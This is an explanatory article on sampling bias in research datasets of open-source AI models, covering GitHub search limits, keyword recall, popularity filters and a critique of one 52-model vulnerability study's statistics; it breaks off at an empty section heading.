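# Sampling bias in datasets of open-source AI models built from GitHub and web searches

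## Background: how a dataset of open-source models is built and what can go missing

Selection bias is the error that arises when the items in a study differ systematically from the items it left out. In phone polls, for example, people who answer differ from people who don't, and dialling more numbers doesn't fix that. Research on open-source AI models, which developers publish for others to download and reuse, has the same problem, often called sampling bias. Nobody keeps a complete register of these models, so a researcher who wants to know how many carry a free licence, or how often their developers fix security holes, has to compile a list first. Researchers usually do this by searching GitHub, the main site for hosting software code, collecting the models that academic papers mention, and searching the web.

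Software researchers lacked good lists to sample from long before language models existed. In *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, Baltes and Ralph (2020) examined how researchers had chosen what to study in 120 articles from four leading outlets. The researchers had used their own judgement in 73% of the 204 selection steps and random selection in about 8%. Baltes and Ralph accept selection by judgement in itself, but object when researchers then describe the resulting sample as representative.

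### Code and weights

A language model consists mostly of millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts the architecture, the parameters and the inference code that runs the model as parts of a model. Making the model also requires code to prepare the training text and carry out the training. A developer can publish any of these and hold back the rest.

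Developers usually put their code on GitHub, where each project has a repository, a folder with the full history of its changes. Repositories on such sites also hold bug reports and documentation (Codabux, Fard and colleagues, 2025, *Teaching Mining Software Repositories*). Researchers like repositories because they show what the maintainers did and when. Visitors can star a repository (bookmark it publicly), fork it (make their own copy) or open a pull request (propose a change that the maintainers may merge). GitHub held more than 5 million AI-related projects in late 2025, up from a million in 2020, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

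Weights usually go to a model hub, a site that hosts trained models for download. Hugging Face is by far the most important. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, describe it as the primary platform for sharing models since 2019 and found 1.88 million models there. Its public model repositories grew from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026). Many are compressed or lightly retrained copies of a smaller number of base models.

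A model can have a page on the hub but no code on GitHub, or a GitHub repository but no weights anywhere. Searching only one of the two sites therefore has a large effect on which models a researcher finds.

### Which models count

People loosely call any model they can download "open-source". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of these models are actually open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, whether or not the training code is public. Meta's Llama models, the usual example, come with inference code but no training code, and their licence restricts how they can be used.

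An open-source AI model in the stricter sense comes with its weights, code and information about its training data, all under terms that allow reuse. When the Open Source Initiative drafted its definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. The Initiative's page *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists twelve of them. Five passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, some for missing components and some for their licences. The Initiative does not treat these results as certifications. A dataset drawn from these twelve models would include five under the strict definition and all twelve under the open-weight definition.

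The strict definition can greatly change findings about how many open models come with information about their training data. In a dataset built on that definition, all of them do, because models without the information are excluded. Longpre and colleagues counted downloads of every kind of model on Hugging Face and found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. By their classification, 2025 was also the first year in which models that were only open-weight were downloaded more than truly open-source ones. A strict dataset of 2025 models would therefore leave out most of what people were downloading.

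Researchers also use criteria that neither definition covers. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open language models, covers any set of weights on Hugging Face, regardless of licence. Other researchers require public code and don't consider weights. Both groups use "open models" in their titles, so anyone comparing their percentages has to check what each one counted.

### The 52-model study

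*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, August 2025) is a compact example of the whole process. Programmers build on ready-made packages that other people wrote, and a security hole in a package can become a hole in every project that depends on it. Liu and colleagues set out to find which packages open-source large language models (LLMs) use, how many of those packages have known holes, and whether the maintainers fix them. For that they needed a list of models with public code.

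Liu and colleagues took their starting list from a literature review by Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2023). *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* surveys research on using language models for programming tasks such as writing code or finding bugs, and a later revision covers papers up to January 2024. Hou, Zhao and colleagues searched seven databases by keyword and found 218,765 papers. They dropped everything under eight pages, which removed nearly two-thirds, though most of those papers would have been irrelevant anyway, since the keywords included terms as broad as "machine learning". They also dropped non-English papers, workshop papers and grey literature (technical reports, theses and the like), but kept recent preprints that passed a quality check. That left 382 papers. Following citations backwards and forwards from these (snowballing) added only 13 more. The final 395 papers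 used 72 different language models, by Liu and colleagues' count.

Liu and colleagues then searched GitHub for a repository for each of the 72 models. When they found none, they searched Google, adding words such as "paper", "source code" or "repository". If they found an academic paper on the model, they checked it for a link to the code. If they still couldn't find the code, they marked the model as unavailable.

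The researchers knew a list drawn from one field's literature would have gaps, so they ran another round of Google searches with terms such as "large language models" and "open-source". This time they read blogs, documentation and community announcements as well as papers, looking for widely publicised models with community support. They found seven that the review had missed, including ChatGLM and Qwen, which brought the total to 52.

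Liu and colleagues entered each version of a model separately. A family with four versions therefore counts four times in every percentage, even if the same few people maintain all four, and the 52 entries represent fewer than 52 independent teams if any family was entered more than once. Liu and colleagues also excluded Hugging Face as a source because most models there have no accessible source code, and without the code there are no package dependencies to examine.

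None of the steps checks a model's licence or whether its weights are available. A model qualifies if it has a findable repository on GitHub, so a project with only inference code, like Llama's, would be included.

Without the seven late additions, 45 entries remain from the original 72 names, so at least 27 names dropped out, and more if some of the 45 are versions of the same model. Many of those 27 or more were never open. Hou and colleagues had included every model that programming researchers used, and the most popular were closed ones like GPT-4 and Codex, which OpenAI offers as a service without publishing their code. The label "unavailable" covers both these closed models and any open model whose code the searches failed to find, but only the omission of open models harms a study of open models.

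### Population, frame and sample

Baltes and Ralph explain the statistical terms for this kind of process as they apply to software research. The target population is everything the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. The sampling frame is the list from which the researcher draws items, and it usually omits part of the population. The sample is the set of items the researcher studies. Coverage is the share of the target population that the frame contains.

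Liu and colleagues use a list of 52 models with GitHub links as their frame, and set out to study every model on it. Their headline result is that 75.8% of language models include at least one package version with a known vulnerability. That figure is 25 out of 33, because only 33 of the 52 repositories had a file listing the packages and versions they need (elsewhere the paper gives this number as 30). The calculation leaves out the other 19 models, which may be just as exposed or less so. The 25 models with a confirmed vulnerability make up 48% of all 52.

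The target population is harder to define. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues write about "LLMs" and "the LLM ecosystem", which could mean every open-source language model, and nobody knows how many there are. Dividing 52 by the 2.96 million entries on Hugging Face would be wrong, since most of those have no code to study and many are copies of one another. Coverage can't be calculated until the population is defined, and the definitional choices from earlier (strict or loose, versions together or apart) all change the result.

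Baltes and Ralph suggest a way around some of these problems. When a selection has many stages, they advise researchers to write down every step and ask how it could bias the result, rather than worry about which stage produced "the frame". Applying this to the 52-model study gives the following.

| Kind of model | Where it drops out | Way back in |
|---|---|---|
| Open model that none of the 395 papers used, for instance one for medical text | List of 72 names | The last Google search, if the model is well known |
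| Model from after January 2024 | List of 72 names | The last Google search, if the model is well known |
| Little-known model with public code on GitHub | List of 72 names, then the last Google search | None |
| Model with weights on Hugging Face and no public code | GitHub search and follow-up Google search | None, because the analysis needs code |
| Model with public code on a site other than GitHub | GitHub search | None, because Liu and colleagues kept to GitHub |
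| Closed model such as GPT-4 | GitHub search and follow-up Google search | None needed, since it lies outside the population |
| Model that a company built for itself and never announced | List of 72 names | None |

The table shows how heavily the dataset depends on the last Google search. DeepSeek's R1, one of the best-known open-weight models of 2025, came out a year after the literature review closed, so it could have entered only through that search. Models outside programming research could also have entered only that way. That search was the least systematic step, with no fixed list of names, and it was designed to find well-known models. GitHub's search tool, which was used for most of the 72 names, also has limits that affect its results.

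Missing models threaten the study's external validity, which is how far its findings hold beyond the items studied. Codabux and colleagues warn that, in repository studies generally, findings about one group of projects may not hold for another because people use repositories in different ways. Liu and colleagues concede that they may have overlooked lesser-known or non-public repositories, especially those that academic papers rarely cite or that are hosted outside GitHub, but they defend the dataset as "representative of the most active and influential projects" in the current field.

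Representativeness is how closely a sample resembles the target population on a stated property. Baltes and Ralph stress that the property must be stated, because a sample can match the population on one property and differ on another. They also cite a list by the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller of ways researchers misuse the word "representative", including as a seal of approval for their own work.

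Liu and colleagues' claim that their set resembles the most active and influential projects has some support. Their repositories have a median of 5,188 stars, so these are clearly not obscure projects. But to show the resemblance, they would need to compare the set with an independent list of such projects, and they offer none. The ages of the repositories don't support the claim either. The average creation year is 2021, and 2019 for the ten models of the older encoder-only type, which fits a list taken from several years of academic papers better than it fits the "current" field of August 2025.

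The defence also changes the population being studied. If a study is about famous projects, missing the obscure ones doesn't matter, but its findings should then be limited to famous projects. Liu and colleagues found that 9 of their 52 projects (17.3%) had merged at least one vulnerability-related pull request, and they conclude that only a small subset of LLM projects actively addresses security issues. This conclusion covers LLM projects in general, and a narrower one would fit the data better.

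### How large the error is

The size of this error follows from a short piece of arithmetic. Take any trait a model can have or lack, such as a merged security fix. Write m for the share of the population that is missing from the dataset, I for the average among the models included, and M for the average among the missing ones. For a yes-or-no trait the average is simply the share of models that have it. The true average over the whole population is the two groups' averages, each weighted by the group's size:

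true average = (1 − m) × I + m × M

The researcher reports I. The error is the reported figure minus the true one:

error = I − (1 − m) × I − m × M = m × (I − M)

In words, the error equals the share missing times the difference between the average of those included and the average of those missing.

Suppose a dataset is missing half of all open-source language models, and a trait occurs in 17% of the included models and 5% of the missing ones. The true share is 11%, so a researcher who reports 17% overstates it by 6 points, which is the missing fraction (0.5) times the 12-point gap. With the same gap, the error would be 1.2 points if a tenth of the models were missing and 10.8 points if nine-tenths were. The 17% is roughly the result for security fixes in the 52-model study. The 5% and the half are invented because nobody has measured either.

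Missing models bias a result only when the share missing, m, is above zero and the missing models differ from the included ones. A dataset can miss nearly all models and still give the right answer if the missing ones are like those it has, while a nearly complete dataset can be off by a few points if the missing ones are very different. Saying only that some models may be missing therefore tells a reader little, because the bias depends just as much on how different those models are.

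Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.966 between a project's stars and its number of security fixes. If popular projects make more of these fixes, and the searches mostly missed unpopular projects, then the missing projects probably make fewer and 17.3% is too high for the field as a whole. This evidence is weaker than the correlation makes it look. The reported p-value matches a sample of nine, so the calculation seems to cover only the nine projects that had any fixes, and one or two very large projects can produce a correlation that high in such a small sample.

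The same reasoning does not carry over to the other findings. A neglected project may well keep old package versions with known vulnerabilities for longer than a popular one does. In that case the 75.8% would be too low, while the 17.3%, from the same 52 models, would be too high. The bias depends on the trait being measured, so a researcher has to assess it separately for each result.

The identity works for averages and shares, but not for correlations or for medians, such as the 56.2 months that Liu and colleagues give as the typical time before a hole becomes public. Missing items can distort correlations and medians too, by amounts that depend on the full spread of values and not just on two averages.

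The size of the bias also depends on what counts as one item. Longpre and colleagues applied a popularity filter, a rule that keeps only items above a threshold of stars, forks, likes or downloads. Their filter dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads and kept 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face. This removed more than half of the models but only 2.4% of downloads. With the same invented gap of 12 points, the identity gives an error of about 6.6 points for the share of models that have a trait, and 0.3 points for the share of downloads that go to models with the trait.

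A researcher sees only I. The other two quantities describe models that the searches never found, so the researcher has to estimate them from other evidence or, if that isn't possible, calculate worst-case bounds, which are the lowest and highest values the result could take whatever the unseen models are like.

### Why a bigger sample doesn't help

Sampling bias is easy to confuse with sampling error, a more familiar kind of error that comes from chance. Someone who repeatedly picks 52 models at random from a complete list will get a somewhat different percentage each time. For a share of 17.3% and a sample of 52, the standard formula (the square root of p × (1 − p) / n) puts the typical size of this error at about 5 points. The error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so with 5,200 models it would be about half a point.

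In the identity for missing items, the error does not depend on sample size. If half the population is absent from the frame and the gap is 12 points, the error is 6 points whether the sample has 52 models or 5,200. Baltes and Ralph give the example of a researcher who wants to study all software projects in Brazil but has a list of only the public-sector ones. A larger random sample from that list gives a more accurate picture of public-sector projects but no information about private ones, because none are on the list.

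With 52 models, the random sampling error and the error from missing models would be similar in size, about 5 and 6 percentage points. With 5,200, missing models would account for nearly all of the error, and the narrow margin beside the percentage would make the result look far more certain than it is. For Liu and colleagues, the 5-point figure is only a reference, because they didn't draw a random sample. They studied every model they found, so the 17.3% has no sampling error as a description of their own list. Any difference between that figure and the true one for open-source language models comes from models missing from the list or from measurement mistakes.

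Finding more models differs from drawing more of them because it lowers m, but it can still increase the error. Suppose 10 models in a population of 100 have some trait. A researcher finds 20 models, 2 of which have the trait, so the reported share is 10%, which is correct. The researcher then runs a second search that favours famous projects and finds 20 more, 6 of which have the trait. The reported share is now 8 out of 40, or 20%, so doubling the coverage has raised the error from zero to 10 percentage points.

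## What GitHub search returns and what it leaves out

Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for models whose names they already had. Researchers without a list of names must search by subject, with keywords such as "LLM", so their dataset depends on what GitHub's search returns. People can search on the website, but researchers who want thousands of repositories use the API, which lets a program send searches and receive the results as data.

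### From keyword to result list

According to GitHub's *Searching for repositories*, a repository search matches keywords against the repository's name, description and topics, which are labels the owner can attach. It searches the README, the document that introduces a project on its front page, only if the query includes "in:readme". It doesn't search the code. It also skips forks by default, so a model retrained in a fork of the original repository won't appear unless the researcher asks for forks.

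GitHub then sorts the matches, by default in "best match" order, which *REST API endpoints for search* explains only as a combination of several factors. Whatever the order, each search returns at most 1,000 results. That is enough for finding one particular item, which is what GitHub designed the tool to do. But if "LLM" matches 40,000 repositories, a researcher who wants all of them gets only 2.5%, selected by GitHub's unpublished formula. Sorting by stars instead returns the 1,000 most-starred repositories, which adds a popularity filter that the researcher may not have intended.

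A query can hold at most 256 characters and five AND, OR or NOT operators, so one search can include no more than six alternative keywords. GitHub also stops any query that runs too long, returns the matches found so far, and sets the field incomplete_results to "true". The search may have found every match before the time-out, but a program that ignores this field will store any partial list as if it were complete. The API gives no warning when it leaves out repositories that the user has no permission to see. If a query names two repositories and the user can open only one, the API returns that one without an error message.

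The documentation also mentions an unclear limit of 4,000 repositories. According to GitHub, the API finds up to 4,000 repositories that match a query's filters and returns results from those. Taken literally, this would cap every repository search at 4,000 matches, but *GitHub API Oddities*, by the code search company Sourcegraph, reports more than 3 million matches in a search for repositories with at least five stars. GitHub's *Searching code* applies the number only to private repositories in code search. Users can search up to 4,000 of these, the most recently updated among the first 10,000 they have access to. The limit most likely applies to searches inside repositories and not to the matching of names and descriptions. Either way, it makes little practical difference to repository searches, because researchers already have to split large searches into pieces much smaller than 4,000.

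### Splitting a search by date

Sourcegraph gets past the 1,000-result cap by splitting searches by repository creation date. Its program first searches the whole period. If there are more than 1,000 results, it cuts the period in half and searches each half separately, and it keeps halving until every slice has at most 1,000 results.

If 40,000 matching repositories are spread evenly over time, halving the search period six times gives 64 slices of 625 results each. Stopping at 32 slices would leave 1,250 results in each, and the API would return only 1,000 of them. The API returns up to 100 results per request, so each of the 64 slices takes seven requests, or 448 in total. Checking the larger periods, which hold too many results, takes another 63 requests. At the permitted rate of 30 requests a minute, the 511 requests take about 17 minutes.

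Matching repositories aren't spread evenly over time. Those that mention "LLM" are probably much more common after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 than before it. Repeatedly halving the date range adjusts to this automatically, because it cuts busy periods into more slices than quiet ones. GitHub accepts creation times down to the second, so a slice can be as short as one second.

*SourceFinder* (2020), a project that collected malware source code, worked around the 1,000-result limit differently, by running each keyword search under seven ranking preferences and merging the lists. This method can return at most 7,000 repositories per keyword, and fewer if the lists overlap, whereas splitting a search by date has no such ceiling.

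Even a sliced search can miss a few results, because their order can change while a program is still reading through the pages, as Sourcegraph found. If a repository moves from the fifth page to the first after the program has read the first, it is left out of the dataset. Shorter slices reduce the problem but don't remove it. When Sourcegraph repeated its searches, it kept finding repositories it had missed before, but it also missed some it had already found.

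### Why keywords miss models

Slicing can recover repositories that match the query, but not those whose text lacks the keyword. This gap is serious for AI models because developers rarely give them descriptive names. None of the twelve models that the Open Source Initiative tested, including Pythia and Mixtral, has "LLM" in its name. A search for that term finds such a model only if its developers also wrote "LLM" in the description, a topic or, when the query includes the extra instruction to search it, the README.

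Owners have added topics to only about 4% of GitHub repositories, according to Balla, Zacchiroli and colleagues (2026) in *DRAGON*, a paper on sorting repositories by subject automatically. They also found that 42% of the projects in Software Heritage, a very large public archive of source code, have no README. In contrast, Hora, Montandon and Costa (2026), in *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?*, found a README.md file in 95.3% of 10,000 active repositories with at least 100 stars. These figures suggest that a README search works much better for well-known projects than for the rest, though they don't measure the effect of popularity exactly because they come from different collections and different ways of detecting the file.

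An English search phrase won't match a model described only in Chinese or Korean, although the description may still include the abbreviation "LLM". Developers of older models often wrote "pre-trained language model", so searching for "large language model" favours recent projects.

Searches for other kinds of software have the same problem. *Domain-Driven Design in Practice* (2026) surveys projects that use domain-driven design, a method of structuring business software. The study combined GitHub topics with README keywords to find more of these projects, but acknowledges that many relevant repositories use none of its keywords.

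Adding keywords to a search returns more repositories, but it is hard to predict how many more. *SourceFinder* retrieved 2,775 repositories with the single keyword "malware", 14,332 with a set of 50 keywords and 97,375 with a set of 137. The obvious keyword alone returned less than 3% as many repositories as the longest list. These counts are unfiltered, however, and a long list also returns many irrelevant repositories.

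Another option is to search for the accounts that own the projects. *Recipe for Discovery* (2025), a study of open-source work at the University of California, used the same keywords to search GitHub for repositories, organisations and users, then added the repositories that the matching accounts owned. For AI models, this would find a repository with an uninformative name if its owner is a company or laboratory with a clear profile.

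### Keywords in studies of AI projects

For *Demystifying Issues, Causes and Solutions in LLM Open-Source Projects*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2024) searched all of GitHub on 11 December 2023 for "LLM" or "Large Language Model" to find projects that use language models as components. They removed by hand the many results that only mentioned language models, such as tutorials and companion repositories for books. They also required at least 9,000 stars, 100 closed issues (resolved bug reports or questions), 10 contributors and an update within the past year, which left 15 projects. They don't report how many repositories the search returned, so readers can't tell how much the keywords narrowed the sample and how much the filters did.

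Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, looked for tools that detect or reduce unfair bias in AI models. They started with 10 tools from earlier research, read the descriptions of known repositories for common terms, and chose 11 keywords, including "AI fairness" and "bias mitigation". They kept the top 10 results for each keyword, which they judged to be enough because the most relevant tools usually appeared among the first five or six. The final list has 62 tools.

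That is a reasonable check on the ranking, but it provides little evidence about tools described in other terms. The keywords came from descriptions of known tools, so the searches favoured tools with similar descriptions. The "best match" formula also had more influence here than in most studies, because only 10 results could be included for each keyword.

Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, recorded how each repository entered their collection, which few studies do. They compiled 139 repositories related to AI systems that carry out research tasks, and none came from undirected GitHub search alone. Existing curated lists supplied 83, a mixture of targeted GitHub searches and links from known repositories supplied 30, and references in papers supplied 15. Nine came from a public leaderboard, one from a proposed addition to a curated list and one from a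 personal recommendation.

The zero partly reflects how Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin kept their records, so it is weaker evidence against keyword search than it appears. They treated GitHub search as a technique within the mixed category, not as its own category. They also never ran a separate broad keyword search to compare its results with the 139.

### Searching inside the code

Code search can find a project that has no useful description. AI programs are usually written in Python, which loads each package with an import line, so a search for "import torch" finds files that use PyTorch, one of the main packages for building AI models.

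The API's code search is also capped at 1,000 results. According to GitHub's documentation, it covers only the default branch, which is usually the main version of the code, and only files smaller than 384 KB. It leaves out repositories with 500,000 files or more, and forks that have no more stars than the original. The newer code search on GitHub's website is less suitable for building a dataset because it shows at most 100 results and, according to GitHub, doesn't support exhaustive searches.

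GitHub's code search can miss inactive repositories. In December 2020, GitHub's *Changes to Code Search Indexing* announced that the company would remove a repository from the code search index after a year without a commit (a saved change to the code) or an appearance in someone's search results. If a team publishes a model's code with a paper and then moves on to its next model, the repository will drop out of the index after a year unless it keeps appearing in other people's search results. The rule therefore favours projects that people are already looking for. GitHub announced it only for code search, so a repository search can still find the same project by name.

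The rule affected the dataset in *Connecting the Models* (Sánchez Cuadrado, 2026), which contains files from model-driven engineering, a way of designing software that is unrelated to AI models. Sánchez Cuadrado noticed that some files known to be on GitHub were missing from the search results. To recover more of them, Sánchez Cuadrado combined searches from February 2022, May 2025 and March 2026 with files from MAR, a dataset collected in 2020, before the change. A project that appeared in 2023 and became inactive the same year could still be missing from all four sources.

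To study bugs in AI software, Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues searched GitHub for Python code that imports TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, and collected 447,948 repositories (*Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, 2023). To get past the cap of 1,000 results per search, they split the searches by file size, in steps of 10 KB from 1 KB to 500 MB. But GitHub's documentation says code search covers only files smaller than 384 KB, so only about 39 of the 50,000 steps for each package could return anything. Those 39 steps could return at most 39,000 results, yet the paper reports 205,071 repositories for PyTorch alone. The description must leave out some detail, perhaps narrower steps for small files, so readers can't judge from it how complete the collection was.

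Importing a package was also a poor sign that a project was an AI system. When Morovati and colleagues checked 30 popular candidates by hand, only 3 qualified. The others included tutorials and programs that used the package for something else. The team added a test for code that trains or runs a model. Of the repositories that remained, it examined the 300 with the most closed issues and pull requests and accepted 40. It also excluded projects with non-English descriptions, which would remove, for example, some Chinese AI projects that the code search had found.

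### Measuring recall

A search's precision is the share of its results that are relevant, and its recall is the share of all relevant items that it finds. If a dataset comes from a single search with no later filtering, the missing share m in the error formula is 1 minus the recall.

Researchers can measure precision by inspecting the repositories they found, as Morovati and colleagues did. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a separate list of relevant repositories to check against. None of the four AI studies measured the recall of its keywords, so the number of projects each one found, from 15 to 447,948, doesn't show how complete its dataset is.

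A researcher could quickly get a rough estimate of recall by running a keyword search with date slices and counting how many of Liu and colleagues' 52 models, all of which have a known GitHub repository, come back. A hypothetical count of 13 would give an estimated recall of 25%. This would probably overestimate recall for open models in general, since the 52 are mostly well known and well-known projects tend to have better documentation. A list that includes obscure models would give a fairer test.

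### The same search on another day

GitHub search can also miss repositories when its index, the catalogue it searches, is incomplete. On 12 September 2025 a faulty update removed about a quarter of all repositories from search results, according to GitHub's *Repository search is degraded* (2025). GitHub restored most of them the next day, but about 1.5% stayed missing while it rebuilt the index, which it expected to finish around 23 September.

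The missing 1.5% was mostly inactive projects. GitHub updates a repository's entry when someone stars it or edits its description, so busy projects reappeared without the repair, while inactive ones stayed missing until it was done. A researcher who collected data that week could not have seen from the search results that these projects were missing.

Searches that fail outright are easier to notice. GitHub (2026) reported that up to 65% of searches in some services timed out or returned an error for nearly two hours on 27 April 2026. A program that records a failed request as an empty page would lose whole date slices.

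GitHub also deliberately changes how its search works. GitHub's *Changes to the code search API* (2023) announced that from April 2023 the API would sort code search results only by best match, so researchers can no longer run the same code search under several rankings. A study that gives its keywords but not its dates is therefore hard to repeat. *Fingerprinting and Building Large Reproducible Datasets* (2023) cites a review of repository studies that found that most could not be reproduced, partly because they omitted timestamps or details of the selection. Researchers can avoid this by publishing the exact queries, the date and time of each run, any time-out flags and the full list of results before filtering.

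### Other lists of repositories

Researchers can also start from an index that someone else maintains instead of using GitHub's search tool. The most convenient is SEART GitHub Search, a website that filters repositories by properties such as licence or number of commits and lets researchers download the complete list of matches. *Sampling Projects in GitHub for MSR Studies* (2021) introduced the index, which then covered 735,669 repositories in ten programming languages. It now covers all GitHub repositories with at least ten stars, according to Hora and colleagues, who used it to find 116,013 active projects and then drew 10,000 at random. The index allows random draws like this, which GitHub's ranked list of at most 1,000 results does not, but it leaves out projects with fewer than ten stars.

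Software Heritage and World of Code are much larger. Balla and colleagues put Software Heritage at more than 350 million repositories and World of Code at a similar size. Software Heritage also includes projects from outside GitHub, which the 52-model study could not reach. Balla and colleagues cite research that found such projects tend to be maintained longer, have more collaborators, and cover different subjects. Leaving them out can therefore bias results as well as shrink the dataset.

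These archives are hard to use because of their size. A full copy of Software Heritage takes up about 2 pebibytes (roughly 2 million gigabytes), and storing it would have cost around $50,000 in 2023. Neither archive keeps GitHub's project descriptions, so a keyword search like GitHub's isn't possible. Balla and colleagues built DRAGON to work without those descriptions. It assigns subjects to repositories from the names of their files and folders, plus the README if there is one. It scored 60.8% on a combined measure of precision and recall, so it still makes many mistakes. Tutko, Henley and Mockus doubted that findings from conveniently chosen projects apply more widely, so in *More Effective Software Repository Mining* (2020) they presented an interface for drawing samples from World of Code.

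Maj, Siek and colleagues (2021) built CodeDJ, a database of GitHub projects that keeps its past states, so a query about an earlier date gives the same answer every time. They used it to repeat a published study with a different selection of projects, and found that the study's conclusions depended on which projects the original researchers had chosen.

GH Archive stores a record of public activity on GitHub and adds new data every hour. A researcher can use it to find projects that were active in a given month, including some that their owners have since removed. It does not include repositories that had no public activity during the recorded period.

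| Index | Coverage | Main gap for a study of AI models | Latest evidence of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEART GitHub Search | GitHub repositories with at least ten stars | Little-known models | Hora and colleagues sampled from it in 2026 |
| Software Heritage | More than 350 million repositories from GitHub and other sites | No descriptions, and topics for only 2% | Balla and colleagues describe it as a current archive in 2026 |
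| World of Code | About as many as Software Heritage | No descriptions | Balla and colleagues describe it as a current collection in 2026 |
| CodeDJ | GitHub projects, with past states | Projects outside GitHub | Maj and colleagues reported constant updates in 2021 |
| GH Archive | Public events on GitHub | Repositories with no recorded activity | *Fingerprinting and Building Large Reproducible Datasets* reported hourly updates in 2023 |

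None of these indexes has a category for AI models, so a researcher still needs keywords, file names or import lines to pick them out.

### What a complete list would contain

A complete list of GitHub repositories would include a very large number that few studies want. In *An in-depth study of the promises and perils of mining GitHub*, Kalliamvakou, Gousios and colleagues examined the site in the mid-2010s, when it held just over 10 million repositories. They found that most projects were personal and inactive, and that about half of registered users had no public activity. By early 2025, GitHub reported more than 420 million public and private repositories, according to Balla and colleagues.

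More recent counts from Morovati and colleagues cover AI code specifically. Of their 447,948 repositories, only about 6% met a minimum of ten stars and forks, and 46% of those had seen no activity in the past year. Morovati and colleagues removed single-person projects only after two further rounds of filtering, so their figures don't show how common such projects were among the 94% that failed the first test, though they were probably more common there than among the projects that passed.

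Kalliamvakou and colleagues also found that almost 40% of pull requests appeared unmerged on GitHub although the maintainers had accepted them. This measurement error would remain even in a complete dataset. Liu and colleagues found that 17.3% of projects had merged a vulnerability-related pull request, a figure that would be too low if some merged fixes appeared as rejected. The 40% figure is about a decade old, however, and may not hold for today's AI projects.

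Researchers usually filter repositories to exclude personal and inactive ones. Cai, Morovati, Hora and their colleagues all required a minimum number of stars, which removes abandoned coursework but also serious models that few people have noticed.

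## Selecting by stars and downloads

Requiring a minimum number of stars removes personal projects and coursework. It is also easy to do, because GitHub's search can sort and filter by stars but not by most properties of the code itself. The minimum can be low. *Source Code Hotspots* (2026), a study of lines of code that change unusually often, required more than ten stars or forks.

Some researchers also treat stars as a sign of quality. *Adoption and Evolution of Code Style and Best Programming Practices* (2026) aimed for a representative set of high-quality Java projects. The researchers worked down GitHub's star ranking until they had 1,036 projects that met their other criteria, the lowest-ranked of which has 1,814 stars.

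### Averages

Filtering by popularity does not bias an average if the trait being measured is unrelated to popularity. If the trait becomes more common as popularity rises, the filtered average is too high.

Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026), in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, measured this effect in 116,211 GitHub repositories where AI coding agents had opened pull requests. They looked for files that help a team direct these agents, such as written rules, in all 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars and in 1,000 from each of three less popular bands. They found at least one such file in 65.3% of the most popular repositories, but in only 21.7% of the whole population after weighting each band by its size.

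A researcher who kept only repositories with more than 100 stars would have reported 65.3% instead of 21.7%, about three times the right figure. These repositories are 2.4% of the population, so the excluded fraction m is 0.976, and the share among the excluded repositories is about 20.6%. The error is 0.976 × (65.3 − 20.6), or about 44 points. Díaz and colleagues point out that even 21.7% is probably too high for repositories that use agents in general, because their data covers only projects where agents were active by July 2025.

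### Correlations

A filter can also distort the relationship between two traits. Here are eight invented models:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Security fixes | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Across all eight models, the average number of fixes is 4.5 and the rank correlation between stars and fixes is 0.90, where 1 would mean that the models have the same order on both. Requiring at least 1,000 stars leaves only models E to H, which raises the average to 6.5 and lowers the correlation to 0.60. The relationship between stars and fixes has not changed, but small reversals between neighbouring models lower the correlation more when the range of stars is narrower.

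Filtering by stars can reverse the correlation between two traits that both attract stars. Suppose that, out of 100 models, 30 have good documentation and a big company behind them, 20 have only the documentation, 20 have only the company, and 30 have neither. Good documentation is more common among the company models (60%) than among the others (40%). If a star minimum removes the 30 models with neither trait, the share with good documentation stays at 60% for company models but rises to 100% for the others. A researcher who sees only the filtered set would conclude that big companies document their models worse. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

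### The correlation of 0.966

The correlation of 0.966 that Liu and colleagues found between stars and security fixes seems to rest on only nine projects. The evidence is its p-value, 0.000024, which is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated. It depends only on the correlation r and the number of projects n, through the statistic

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

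so a reader can work back to n. Nine projects give the reported value. Eight would give about 0.0001 and ten about 0.000006, while all 52 would give something near 10⁻³⁰. The p-value that Liu and colleagues report for forks also fits nine.

Those are almost certainly the nine with at least one vulnerability-related pull request. Leaving out the other 43 also filters the sample by the outcome being studied. Some of them may have many stars, and including those would lower the correlation.

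A single project could also account for the correlation of 0.966 among the nine. Suppose eight of them have between 5,000 and 40,000 stars, in steps of 5,000, and 4, 2, 5, 3, 5, 2, 4 and 3 pull requests. The correlation among these eight is about −0.1. Adding a ninth project with 150,000 stars and 72 pull requests, which brings the total to the 100 pull requests that Liu and colleagues found, raises the correlation to 0.96. These star counts are invented, but they show that the nine could have a correlation of 0.966 even if stars and pull requests were unrelated among the other eight.

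There is also evidence that popular projects fix more among the packages that the models depend on. Liu and colleagues found that packages with fixed vulnerabilities had a median of 63,144 stars, compared with 13,079 for packages with vulnerabilities that nobody fixed. But three packages account for 71% of the vulnerabilities in the study, so a few big projects may dominate this comparison too.

### Starred projects compared with other developed projects

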